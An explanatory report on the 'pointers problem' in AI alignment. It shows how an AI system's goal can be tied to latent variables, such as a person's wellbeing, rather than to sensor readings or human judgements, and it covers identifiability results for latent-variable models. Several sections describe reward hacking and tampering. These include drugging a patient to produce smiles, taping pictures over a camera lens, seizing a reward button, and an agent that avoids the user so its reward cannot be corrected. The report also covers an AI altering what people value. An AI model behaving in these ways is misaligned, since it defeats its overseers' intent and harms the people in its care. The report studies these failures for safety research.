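# The pointers problem: tying an AI system's goal to the concepts in its learned world model

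## What the pointers problem is

The pointers problem is how to make an AI system's goal refer to what people want when the system's concepts may not match theirs. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them. Most of what people want, such as a patient's recovery or a friend's happiness, can't be observed directly. To bring such things about, an AI system needs a goal that refers to them. But the system describes the world using concepts it learned in training, and these may differ from human concepts.

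### World models, latent variables and goals

Suppose a woman's elderly father lives alone in another city, and she wants him to be well. She only hears his voice on the phone, sees an occasional photograph, and gets a thermometer reading from him when she asks. From these she infers whether he is ill and whether he is lonely. She can do this because she has a rough mental model in which illness causes fever, fever raises the reading, and loneliness makes his voice flat.

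Researchers call this kind of machinery a world model, meaning whatever a brain or computer uses internally to represent and predict its environment. Her father's illness and his loneliness are latent variables in her world model, which means that she infers them from observations and never observes them directly. A model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. Her ontology includes fathers, illnesses and moods. A doctor's includes many more kinds of illness, and a physicist's atom-by-atom description of the same flat might not include fathers at all.

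Here, a goal is a function that takes the values of some variables and returns a number, the utility, for how good the situation is. The daughter's goal takes her father's health and mood as inputs. The thermometer reading is not an input, because she cares about it only as a clue to his health.

A numerical example shows why the inputs matter. Suppose she thinks her father is well on 90 percent of days, and that he sounds cheerful on 95 percent of his good days and 40 percent of his bad ones. When he sounds cheerful, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence) puts the probability that he is well at 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.040), or about 96 percent. If somebody then coaches him to sound cheerful on every call, her estimate will be about 96 percent every day, up from an average of 90. A helper whose goal is to raise her estimate would count this as a success,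 even though he is ill as often as before.

### Wentworth's statement of the problem

The problem, as alignment researcher John Wentworth describes it in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), is that human values are a function of humans' latent variables. His example is an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank those worlds. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that gets little news coverage. The person would hate that world, but the pictures mostly don't show the killing, so they rank it about as high as the others. When the pictures do show mass graves, usually in a news broadcast, the person ranks the world low. The AI may then conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news.

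To find out what goes wrong, Wentworth replaces the human with an idealised agent. Its world model is a causal graph, a set of variables X with arrows running from causes to effects, and it picks the action x* that maximises

E[ u(X) | do(X_a = x*) ]

Here u is the agent's utility function, X_a is the variable for its own action, and E is the average over everything the agent considers possible. The "do" means that the agent sets X_a rather than learning its value. The agent has no biases, reasons perfectly from what it knows, and is separate from its environment. Real people fall far short of this ideal, but if the problem arises even for this agent, better human reasoning would not remove it.

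The problem arises because most of the variables in X are latent. The agent infers trees, cars and other people from raw sense data, and even a perfect reasoner could not recover the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. The utility function u takes the true values of these latent variables as its inputs. E[u(X)] is only the agent's estimate of how well things are going, and the agent may never learn u(X), which is what it cares about. Wentworth's example is a customer who pays to have a name engraved on a plaque and launched out of the solar system. If the engraver skips the job, the customer's wish is unmet even though the customer will never find out. Wentworth got the idea from reading about the economics of the firm, where incentive schemes run into trouble when nobody can tell what happened, even in hindsight.

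Wentworth also supposes that the agent evaluates its world model "lazily" and never works out most of it, much as a program can define an infinite list but compute only the entries it needs. To choose between two actions, the agent needs only the difference they make to utility, and most actions make no predictable difference to most of the world. So a person can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever having thought about that stranger. The person's choices may therefore carry no information about how much the stranger's happiness matters to them.

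An AI that wants to help such an agent is therefore trying to optimise a function whose inputs are variables in the agent's world model. Wentworth lists several possible problems. The inputs may not correspond to anything in the AI's world model, or to anything in the physical world, as when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts. The agent may never have estimated the inputs, and the data it has seen may not be enough to determine the inputs' values. The agent's model may also make poor predictions.

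The pointers problem is to determine which functions of which variables in the environment, or in a second world model, correspond to the latent variables in one agent's world model, if any do. Wentworth adds the harder question of how to define "correspond" concretely enough to turn the definition into an objective for an AI.

The word "pointer" describes how this looks to the person whose model it is. The daughter experiences her father's illness as a fact about him in the other city, rather than as a variable in a model, and the variable points to that fact. More generally, a pointer is whatever picks out the thing a goal is about, which is called the referent. A pointer could be a formula, a set of labelled examples, a direction in a neural network or a phrase. Some pointers have no referent, such as people's perfectly usable concept of a perpetual motion machine. Others clearly have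 one. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different world model would notice the pattern that humans call "tree", since you can learn a good deal about the next tree by examining one.

### Why Wentworth called it the main barrier

Wentworth judged the pointers problem to be the "primary conceptual barrier to alignment right now", both for theory-driven approaches and for those that build on ordinary machine learning. The one exception was AI that purely imitates humans, which has other problems, mostly those of the humans it imitates.

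Before an AI can learn human values, someone has to be able to say what it would be learning, which requires some account of what the inputs to those values are. Without that account, Wentworth argues, the task resembles learning to imitate grep, a text-search program, without access to any text.

If the AI plans with the human's world model, it inherits that model's mistakes and will often be wrong about what its actions do. If it plans with its own, better model, the variables that u depends on may not exist there. Improving the AI's model doesn't solve this second problem, and nobody can redesign the human's model. Changing the picture-ranking scheme so that people rank the AI's possible actions directly runs into the same difficulty. It works only if people can foresee the consequences, their models are accurate, and the actions fit into those models. A medieval farmer asked to approve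 a plan for genetic engineering would meet none of these conditions.

If people care about things they infer, it is hard to dispute that the problem can arise. Ranking it above every other conceptual obstacle is a much bigger claim, because that depends on how often a human concept really lacks a counterpart in an AI's world model, which a thought experiment about an ideal agent can't settle. The claim also dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. In a review printed under the essay, Vanessa Kosoy called the question important but not especially new, since Peter de Blanc had earlier described a single agent whose goal stops being well defined when its own ontology changes. Kosoy's main complaint was that the ideal agent has one fixed world model, whereas people learn. A person's utility function has to make sense under every model the person might come to hold, and that requirement may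 help resolve the dilemma.

### Demski's pointers to value, and five problems under one name

Wentworth took the name from posts by Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but said that the two of them might not mean quite the same thing by it, and their meanings did differ slightly. In his posts on "stable pointers to value", including *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Demski asks how to point a system at what people want in a way that the system's own cleverness doesn't undermine. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give the example of programmers who press a reward button whenever the AI does something they like. A capable system that maximises reward does better by seizing the button than by working out what the programmers want. Demski and Garrabrant describe the challenge as referring to values indirectly without giving the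 system a reason to tamper with the place where the values are kept.

In the button story, the goal has something to point at, which the system might corrupt, but in Wentworth's story there may be nothing to point at. *Embedded Agency* also raises the second problem, in a passage on high-level models. It says that everything people value seems to exist only in models that include objects like tables and chairs, and that a better model might leave some of those objects out.

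After a number of conversations in which people took different things to be "the" pointers problem, Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, pulled the strands apart. In the background is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once somebody optimises for it, which is why a roughly right pointer is seldom good enough. Then come five problems:

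1. Amplified values. People can't evaluate large or complicated options well, so optimising for their verdicts is a mistake. What would it even mean for them to evaluate their own values better? One proposal takes the winner of an idealised debate between AI systems, with a human as judge.
2. Compressed pointers. Nobody can write out human values in full. Some small amount of information has to direct the system towards them, so that it learns the rest in an appropriate way.
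3. Identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. Human choices do not single out one set of human values, and Stuart Armstrong showed that a preference for simple explanations fails to fix this: a learner can end up with exactly the reverse of the right values.
4. Ontology mismatch. One agent's concepts may have no exact counterpart in another agent's world model, so that even a perfect record of human values would be in terms the AI does not use.
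5. Wireheading and manipulation. The system may take over its own reward signal (wireheading), or it may change what people want into something easier to supply.

By Demski's reading, Wentworth's essay is mainly about ontology mismatch, with some amplification mixed in.

Demski uses depression to illustrate ontology mismatch. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes low mood, bad sleep and other symptoms. Many psychologists think it is really a set of symptoms that keep each other going, with no single underlying cause. An AI might model all those links in detail and have no variable for depression, while the people it works for want depression gone and can't hold the detailed model in their heads. The AI could convince them that depression is cured, which is plainly the wrong outcome, or it could use their cruder model and treat people less well than its own model would allow.

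Wentworth proposes translating between the two models. Demski is not convinced, partly because a good translation may not exist, and a system that settles for the best available one won't detect that it has failed. Demski would rather start from the standpoint of the person being helped. That person can come to believe that someone else's estimates of depression are more accurate than their own, as most people would if the estimates came from a prize-winning psychiatrist. On this view, the AI should use whichever models people judge to track the things they care about. This is attractive, but it depends heavily on whether people can judge that well when the AI knows far more than they do.

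The rest of this report focuses mainly on ontology mismatch. It also gives close attention to identifiability, because nobody can safely point to a variable that the data cannot determine. It discusses compressed pointers and manipulation where they affect those two problems, and mostly leaves out amplified values, which is a large topic of its own.

### Specification, installation and aimability

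Giving an AI a goal involves two tasks. The first is specification, which means stating the goal precisely enough that a system pursuing exactly what was stated would do what the person meant. If a woman buys her father a care robot and tells it to keep his thermometer reading under 37.5 degrees, the robot can comply by dipping the thermometer in cold water. The fault is then in the specification, because the robot did what she said.

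The second job is installation, which means getting a trained system to pursue the specified goal. Suppose the makers reward the robot only when doctors, who are never wrong, have confirmed that the person in its care is healthy. Suppose also that in all the homes used for training, the healthy people were the ones who stayed indoors. The robot may come out of training with the goal of keeping people indoors, and it will then lock the door on a man who needs a walk. This is a failure of installation, because the goal was specified correctly. Researchers disagree about which job the pointers problem belongs to.

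Aimability is the ability to make a system pursue an intended goal, whatever that goal is. The robot is aimable if a burglar could get it to empty the flat as reliably as the daughter can get it to nurse. *“AI Alignment” is a Dangerously Overloaded Term*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts aimability with "goalcraft", the choice of good goals. It compares aimability to building a car's engine and goalcraft to deciding where to drive.

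MIRI's *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* (2023) holds that most of the alignment problem is making an AI aimable at any goal. It expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle of makeshift parts with no distinct "goal slot", whose eventual behavior will depend on how they resolve their internal conflicts. If so, there would be no place in the system to put even a perfect goal specification. The post clarifies this view but doesn't argue for it. Still, the view points to a limit on what a good pointer could achieve, since a system can have exactly the right concept of a healthy father without stably pursuing anything.

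Someone who wants the robot to look after the father's actual health has to answer roughly these questions, in this order:

1. What should the goal depend on: the thermometer reading, the daughter's opinion of her father's health, or his health?
2. Does the robot's world model have a variable for his health, and could its data have settled which variable that is?
3. Where in the system is that variable, and does it follow his health or only what people would believe about his health?
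4. Which formula, examples or words pick out that variable and nothing else?
5. What makes the robot's behaviour depend on it?
6. Will the pointer still have the same referent once the robot has learned more and its world model has changed?

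## Choosing what the goal depends on

The goal of the daughter's care robot could depend on what its sensors register, on what somebody thinks of the outcome, or on how her father actually is. On most days these improve or worsen together, so the choice hardly matters until the robot can improve one without the others.

### The same choice under three goals

Suppose the father is feeling low and the robot has two options. It can comfort him by talking with him, which makes him content with probability 0.8. After a talk, he smiles exactly when he is content. Or it can give him a drug that is certain to make him smile but leaves him content with probability 0.3. Either way, the robot then photographs him and sends the picture to his daughter, who sees nothing else. She puts the probability that he is content at 0.9 if the picture shows a smile and at 0.1 if it doesn't.

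Let a be the robot's action, O the photograph, and C his contentment, which is 1 if he is content and 0 if he isn't. Each goal gives the robot a different expected utility to maximise:

- Sensor reading: E[ r(O) | do(a) ], where r(O) is 1 if the photograph shows a smile and 0 otherwise.
- Human judgement: E[ J(O) | do(a) ], where J(O) is the daughter's probability that he is content once she has seen the photograph.
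- Latent variable: E[ u(C) | do(a) ], where u(C) is simply C.

The robot works out all three averages with its own world model, which in this example has the probabilities right.

| What the goal depends on | Comfort | Drug | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smile in the photograph | 0.8 | 1.0 | Drug |
| The daughter's judgement | 0.74 | 0.9 | Drug |
| His contentment | 0.8 | 0.3 | Comfort |

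After a talk he smiles four times out of five, so the 0.74 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1. After the drug he always smiles, so she is always 90 percent sure that he is content.

In every row the robot knows that the drug will probably leave him unhappy. If its goal depends on smiles or on the daughter's judgement, that knowledge doesn't affect what it does, so a cleverer robot would still give him the drug.

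### Telling the judge about the drug

Now let somebody tell the daughter which action the robot took. Her judgement becomes J(O, a), and if she knows what the drug does, she puts his chance of being content at 0.3 however broadly he smiles. Comforting him still scores at least 0.74, so the robot comforts him. More generally, if her probabilities are right for every action, then

E[ P(C = 1 | O, a) | do(a) ] = P(C = 1 | do(a)),

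because averaging a correct estimate over everything she might see gives back the true probability. A goal that depends on her judgement then ranks the actions exactly as a goal that depends on his contentment would.

The remedy works only as well as she understands the actions. Suppose she learns the drug's name and reads in a brochure that it lifts the mood. If she ends up more than 80 percent sure that he is content, the robot will again choose the drug. More options make this worse. Say the robot can choose among 1,000 drugs and she is right about 990 of them. A robot that seeks her highest verdict will choose whichever of the other ten she overrates most, so being right about 99 percent of the drugs protects her very little.

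If she relies on the robot's own report, that report is one more observation the robot can shape. Her world model also can't represent some actions, just as the medieval farmer's couldn't represent genetic engineering.

Wentworth's hidden genocide example has the same structure, where J(O) is people's ranking of the pictures. Telling people which worlds contain a genocide would correct the ranking, but the AI would first have to know that this was worth telling them.

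*The Pointers Problem* points out that calling the ranking a mistake assumes there is a true value that people's estimates miss. That assumption was safe in the smile example, which stipulated a variable for contentment in the robot's model. Outside such examples, somebody has to show that the variable exists.

### The delusion box

The drug changes the father's face, but a robot could also bypass him by taping a picture of a smile over its lens. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied agents that can alter their own inputs like this, and called any mechanism that allows it a delusion box. The outside world produces an observation o_e, which passes through the box and reaches the agent as o = d(a, o_e). The agent writes the program d as part of its action. At the start, the box passes every observation through unchanged.

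Their agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate. One variant maximises reward, which arrives as part of its observations and is at most 1. Let p be the probability it gives to having a delusion box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box. The expected reward from using the box is at least p. The expected reward from leaving it alone is at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), because even with no box the reward can't exceed 1. So the agent will use the box once p is greater than 1/(2 − r̄). If honest comforting earns the robot 0.8 on average, it will use the box by the time it is about 83 percent sure of having one.

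Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would also use the box to control their own observations. An agent whose goal is some pattern in its observations feeds itself the shortest string that contains the pattern, and an agent that wants to predict its observations feeds itself something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids relying on the box, since it learns nothing from data it made up. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best design for artificial general intelligence. But it would be little use to the daughter, because it might find out a great deal about her father's health without having any reason to improve it.

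### Utility computed from a world model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, argued that an agent could care about something other than knowledge and still leave the delusion box alone, if it computed utility from its world model. He starts with an everyday example. His dogs are out of sight, probably resting in the kitchen, and he cares how they are, so a delusion about them would get him nothing he wants.

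The method has two steps. The agent first finds the model q that best explains h, its history of actions and observations. It then computes

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

where z is a possible history of the model's hidden states. In words, the agent considers everything that might be going on behind its observations, scores each possibility, and weights the score by how likely that possibility is. The history has to include actions. A robot that remembers taping a picture over its lens won't treat the picture as news about the father.

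Hibbard proves that a small agent of this kind does not tamper with its sensors. The environment has three on-off variables, and the agent sees two of them. It gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third, which it can infer because the third always takes the value that one of the visible variables had a step earlier. The agent can also overwrite its own observations. But the environment departs from its usual pattern about once in a hundred steps, so an agent that did this would lose track of the variables and its guesses would drift towards chance. In a second example, the agent has to predict a variable it normally sees, and overwriting the sensor would cut its long-run utility from 0.875 to 0.5.

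Both examples reward the agent for guessing a variable correctly, which makes accurate sensors directly valuable. The care robot gets no such reward, but it still has no incentive to cover the lens, because covering it does nothing for the father's contentment.

A drawback of a model-based utility function is that the designer has to write it before the agent has learned its model. For chess, the designer can write the whole model by hand. Hibbard considers such a function impossible for an environment nobody knows anything about. The physical world falls between these cases, so the designer writes a specification, perhaps using text, images or recordings, and the agent looks for something in its learned model that matches it.

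In the small example, the specification refers to "the variable the agent doesn't observe", and there happens to be only one. With two unobserved variables it would be ambiguous, and with none it would refer to nothing. Hibbard also considers a utility function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy. To use it, the agent has to recognise both John Smith and his health in a model that didn't exist when the designers wrote the function. Hibbard assumes an algorithm for this matching is available and expects the designers to know enough about the physical world to make it work. If nothing matches, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case a match appears later.

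Most of the pointers problem lies in that assumption. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a counterexample. The state of the world includes the agent's own delusion, so a utility function can depend on the state and still assign maximum utility to a delusion that fixes the reward at 1. Likewise, the care robot's world model has a variable for the photograph as well as one for the father's contentment. If the goal is attached to the photograph, the robot will give him the drug, even though the goal now depends on a variable in a world model. A footnote in the paper reports Hibbard's objection that his utility functions are different in spirit. He is right, since he means the utility to depend on things like John Smith's health, but the matching step still has to find the variables that represent those things.

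The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. A robot that wrongly believed the drug made people content would also hand it out, but unlike a robot that counts smiles, it would stop once it learned the truth.

An accurate model also doesn't protect people from an AI that changes what they value. In the later book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) has the AI learn human values statistically, which gives it a new incentive to alter the people it learns from so that they become easier to please. He proposes judging outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. If outcomes were judged by the views the daughter held before she met the robot, the robot would gain nothing by persuading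 her that it is fine to sedate her father.

### Reward tampering

Most practical work on agents uses reinforcement learning, which trains a system by giving it numerical rewards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an agent can interfere with those rewards. The agent can change the program that computes the reward or the information that program receives. The paper illustrates both with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area.

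In the version where the reward program can be changed, the designers want diamonds but the program starts out rewarding rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also change the settings itself by standing on certain squares. An ordinary reward-maximiser sets the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects everything.

The remedy is to have the agent score every possible future with its current reward function. At step k, the agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over future states S_t, instead of the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), where Θ stands for the program's settings. Tampering with its later settings then does not raise the score. But an agent that foresees its later self following different settings will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks, because a correction counts as a loss under its current settings. An agent that plans as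 if its current settings would last forever has no reason to avoid the user or touch the squares, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

An agent can change the information its reward depends on, for example by taping pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. To address this, Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's idea of computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. If the agent also plans as if its current model will stay the same, it has no reason to tamper with the model that produces those beliefs. But this solves the problem only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

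A reward function that takes an agent's beliefs as input might misread them. If an agent is 90 percent confident that the world is in state 1 and not state 2, one model might record this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first format would encourage the opposite behaviour in an agent that used the second. A designer can check which number is which when there are only two, but a trained network may hold its beliefs in thousands of unlabelled numbers, and then somebody has to discover how they represent a fact such as "the father is content". The beliefs must also contain that information. If nothing the agent observes ever reveals whether the father is content, training a model to predict observations gives it no incentive to represent this.

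Everitt and colleagues also discuss agents that treat the intended reward function as unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Such an agent gains nothing by faking the feedback, because faked feedback isn't evidence about the intended reward function. De Font Reaulx draws a similar contrast between the usual setup, in which the agent both learns from reward and aims to maximize it, and one in which a latent quantity determines what is valuable and reward is only an observation of that quantity.

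This moves the difficulty to the relation between the evidence and what it is evidence for. The designer has to specify that relation, because the agent never observes the true reward and so can't learn from data how feedback relates to that reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* describes what can happen if nobody specifies it. When people send the article's idealised agent a large reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because every time the people were satisfied, they also sent the reward.

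These designs can remove an agent's reason to tamper if their stated assumptions hold, but Everitt and colleagues say that specifying a good reward function remains an open problem. A designer who wants the father to be content still needs a variable for his contentment and a way to tell the agent which variable that is.

### Can training point a goal at the world?

In all of these designs, somebody writes down the agent's objective and the agent then pursues it. Developers make neural networks differently, by repeatedly adjusting the network's internal numbers in whatever direction improves its score in training.

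Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in 2022 that no known method of training on sense data, rewards and human ratings can deliberately make a system's goals point at particular things in the environment. In principle, such training can at most align a system with some function of those inputs. Yudkowsky holds that a sufficiently powerful system would be lethal if it maximised any such function that people know how to write. Whatever a webcam shows, terrible things could be happening out of shot. Human raters make systematic mistakes, so the best predictor of their ratings will predict the mistakes as well.

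The claim implies that developers can train the care robot to pursue smiles or the daughter's approval, but that it would come to pursue the father's contentment only by luck. Yudkowsky accepts that this could happen, because humans ended up caring at least partly about things outside their own minds.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner replied that this misunderstands what reward does. When a network earns a reward, training strengthens the computations that led to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin was processing information about rubbish and bins when it earned the reward, so training strengthens those computations, and the robot need not represent reward at all. If he is right, nobody has to find a function of webcam images that is safe to maximise, because the trained system won't be maximising one.

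Turner adds that nobody knows how to make a trained network reliably care about its sense data either. Selecting systems for high reward also selects them just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward. If comforting people was the only way to make them smile during training, a reward for smiles favoured robots that pursued people's contentment as much as robots that pursued smiles.

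The reply is a strong objection to inferring that a system will want reward because training uses reward. Ring and Orseau's agent chooses the delusion box only because they defined it as a reward-maximiser, and Turner agrees that AIXI would behave the same way. The reply is much weaker against the narrower claim that nobody can deliberately give a system a goal about the world. Turner grants that nobody is known to have a reliable way of making superintelligent agents learn values compatible with human ones. The father takes a risk with a robot that might have learned to want either contentment or smiles, and a reward that fits both can't reduce that risk.

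It is also unclear how many systems the reply covers. Turner's analysis was mainly about methods that adjust behaviour directly, without planning through a model of the environment. The writer Gwern objects that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to a forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*. Turner had originally asked why a system early in its training would have any thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. In 2025 he conceded that such thoughts may be present from the start, because developers now usually begin with a language model already trained on a lot of text about rewards and how AI systems earn them. He now treats this as an empirical question.

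## Can the data settle which variable is which

Suppose the designers have decided that the care robot's goal should depend on the father's contentment. They now need a variable for contentment in the robot's world model. The robot can fill in the missing half of a photograph of him, and its forecasts of the next photograph are nearly always right. This accuracy doesn't show that the model has a variable for contentment, even though contentment helps to explain how he looks. Two models can have different latent variables and still give every possible observation the same probability, in which case no amount of successful prediction favours one over the other.

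In an identifiable model, two different settings of the parameters can't produce the same distribution of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate a failure of identifiability with a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4 both give 69 percent heads. A million tosses would give a very accurate estimate of the ratio but would not determine the mean.

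### A rotation that leaves no trace

Let z₁ be the father's contentment and z₂ his drowsiness, each measured in standard deviations from his average. Assume that they are independent and standard normal. A decoder, the part of a model that turns latent variables into observations, produces the photograph x = f(z₁, z₂).

A second model uses different latent variables:

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2
w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

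The second model's variables are the first model's rotated by 45 degrees. Its decoder undoes the rotation and then applies f. If the father is fairly content and no drowsier than usual, the first model has (1, 0) and the second has (0.71, −0.71). The second decoder turns this back into (1, 0) and produces the same photograph.

The two models also predict each photograph with the same frequency. The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, and a rotation doesn't change distances. So w₁ and w₂ are also independent standard normal variables.

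But the models differ on what it means to change one variable. Raising w₁ by 1 while holding w₂ fixed raises the father's contentment and drowsiness by 0.71 each. Raising w₂ by 1 while holding w₁ fixed lowers his contentment by 0.71 and raises his drowsiness by 0.71. A robot that maximises w₁ would make him 3 units drowsier even if that made him 1 unit less content, because w₁ would still rise by 1.41. It would end up sedating him, even though nobody told it to pursue smiles.

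Any other angle would work as well as 45 degrees. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) point out in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that this affects the variational autoencoder, a popular kind of network that compresses data into a few latent variables and learns to rebuild the data from them. Its latent variables usually have this round normal distribution. Training can get the distribution of observations right, but it doesn't generally guarantee that anything else the network has learned is correct.

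### Nonlinear models have more ways to go wrong

The trick seems to depend on the normal distribution's rotational symmetry. If z₁ and z₂ were uniform instead, the possible pairs would fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees would give a diamond. At the diamond's right-hand tip, w₁ is at its maximum and w₂ must be zero, so the rotated variables are not independent. Requiring the latent variables to be independent would then rule them out.

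Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this fact to recover latent variables from linear mixtures, such as several voices picked up by several microphones. It works if the latent variables are independent and no more than one of them is normally distributed. ICA can't determine their order, scale or sign, but this usually does little harm.

A photograph is not a linear mixture of mood and drowsiness, though. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if the decoder can be any function at all, there are always infinitely many solutions. They published the full paper in 1999. A later review, *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning* by Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), traces the construction back to work by Darmois in the 1950s. Put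 the observed quantities in any order and define

zᵢ = P(Xᵢ ≤ xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Suppose x₁ is the width of the father's smile and x₂ is how wide open his eyes are. Then z₁ is the rank of this smile among all his smiles, as a fraction, and z₂ is the rank of his eye opening among photographs with the same smile, also as a fraction. z₂ is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the smile, so z₁ and z₂ are independent, and together they determine x₁ and x₂ exactly.

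This model is flawless, yet one of its "latent" variables is just the width of the smile. Starting with the eyes gives another flawless model, in which the eye opening is latent. Hyvärinen and his co-authors call it absurd that an observed quantity should always count as one of the hidden sources. If the care robot's goal were attached to z₁, it would look like a goal about a latent variable, but the robot would use the drug.

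In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a related theorem. Given two or more independent latent variables, there are infinitely many ways to scramble them so that every new variable depends on every old one while the joint distribution stays the same. One way is to stretch each variable until it is normally distributed, rotate the variables together, and then undo the stretching. A learning method given only the observations can't distinguish the scrambled version from the original.

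### What happened with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues note that the theorem covers arbitrary data, and real data might have structure that a learning method happens to favour. To test this, they took six methods meant to give each factor behind a set of images, such as an object's size or position, its own latent variable. They ran every method at six strengths on seven sets of images whose true factors were known, with 50 random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training) for each combination. They scored the resulting models, more than 12,000 in total, on six measures of how cleanly the latent variables separated the factors.

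On average, the choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variation in scores. Method and strength together explained 59 percent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, a run with bad settings often beat one with good settings.

To see whether a researcher could pick out the good runs afterwards, Locatello and colleagues tried quantities that need no labels, such as the error in rebuilding the images, but found no clear relation to the scores. They also took settings that had done well in one case and tried them in another. With the same measure and images but a new seed, these settings did at least as well as a random choice 80.7 percent of the time. With different images and a different measure, that fell to 54.9 percent, barely better than chance.

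The images were simple and the methods are old, so we can infer little about today's systems from the percentages. The difficulty of picking out good runs seems more general, because by the theorem, the right model and a scrambled one can rebuild the images equally well. A model can also score badly and still contain the information. The rotated variables w₁ and w₂ would score badly, but anyone who knew the angle could calculate the father's contentment as 0.71w₁ − 0.71w₂.

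### What restores identifiability

Researchers have found several ways around these results, but all of them need extra information or an extra assumption about how the latent variables produce the data.

Suppose each photograph is labelled with the day of the week, and the daughter phones on Sundays. Some calls go well and some badly, so on Sundays his contentment has a variance of 4 instead of 1, while his drowsiness is unaffected. The rotated variables w₁ and w₂ have a correlation of −0.6 on Sundays. If the model's latent variables have to be independent on every day of the week, this correlation rules out the rotated ones.

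Khemakhem and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. The latent variables must be independent once the label is known, and the label must change their distributions in sufficiently varied ways. With n latent variables, each having k adjustable features of its distribution, the proof requires at least nk + 1 different label values. For contentment and drowsiness, each with an adjustable mean and variance, that means at least five kinds of day. The decoder must give different observations for different latent states, apart from noise. It must also be the same for every label, so the guarantee no longer holds if a different camera takes the Sunday photographs.

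Under some further technical conditions, the method then recovers all the latent variables up to their order and a separate rescaling of each, which may be nonlinear. But if the variables are normal, labels that only shift their averages don't rule out the rotation. In the Sunday example, if the phone calls raised his average contentment without changing its variance, the rotated variables would have new averages on Sundays but would still be independent.

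In a test on artificial data with five latent variables and 40 label values, the recovered variables had an average correlation of over 95 percent with the true ones, while three methods that did not use the labels failed. Khemakhem and colleagues had also claimed that the theorem held for discrete observations, but they withdrew that claim after finding an error in the proof. This matters for language models because text is discrete.

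Theorems of this kind also assume unlimited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that the main label-based methods have no guarantees for any finite number of samples, so practitioners don't know how many they need. The paper tries to derive that number. A designer with five kinds of day and 300 photographs can't assume that the theorem's conclusion is even approximately true.

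**Interventions.** If somebody could hold the father's contentment at its average, z₁ would be 0 and the rotated variables would always be equal, which would show that they are mixtures. This assumes that the intervention acts on only one latent variable and leaves the decoder unchanged, and in general each variable needs its own intervention. These conditions are easier to meet in a laboratory than in the father's flat. Nobody can set his contentment directly, and a visit from his daughter changes his mood, his alertness and probably his appetite.

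A photograph and a phone recording from the same moment both reflect whatever lies behind them, but a smudge on the camera lens would probably affect only the photograph. Natural latents rely on the same redundancy, since they can be recovered from each part of the data alone. But drowsiness affects both a person's face and voice, so finding what the views share isn't enough to separate it from contentment. Methods for separating them usually assume that the views are different enough, and that whatever distorts one latent variable between views is independent of what distorts another.

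**Sparsity.** Suppose an old man's smile depends only on his contentment and his eyelids only on his drowsiness. In the rotated model, each feature depends on both latent variables, so a preference for models with few links picks out the original. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) applies the same preference to interventions on cells, by assuming that each experimental treatment changes only a few latent variables, without specifying in advance which ones. The assumption is risky for a concept like contentment, which affects sleep, appetite, posture and much else, because the sparsest model might split it into several variables.

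*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA with Unconditional Priors* uses no labels and explores other restrictions on the decoder, such as requiring the effects of any two latent variables on the observations to be at right angles.

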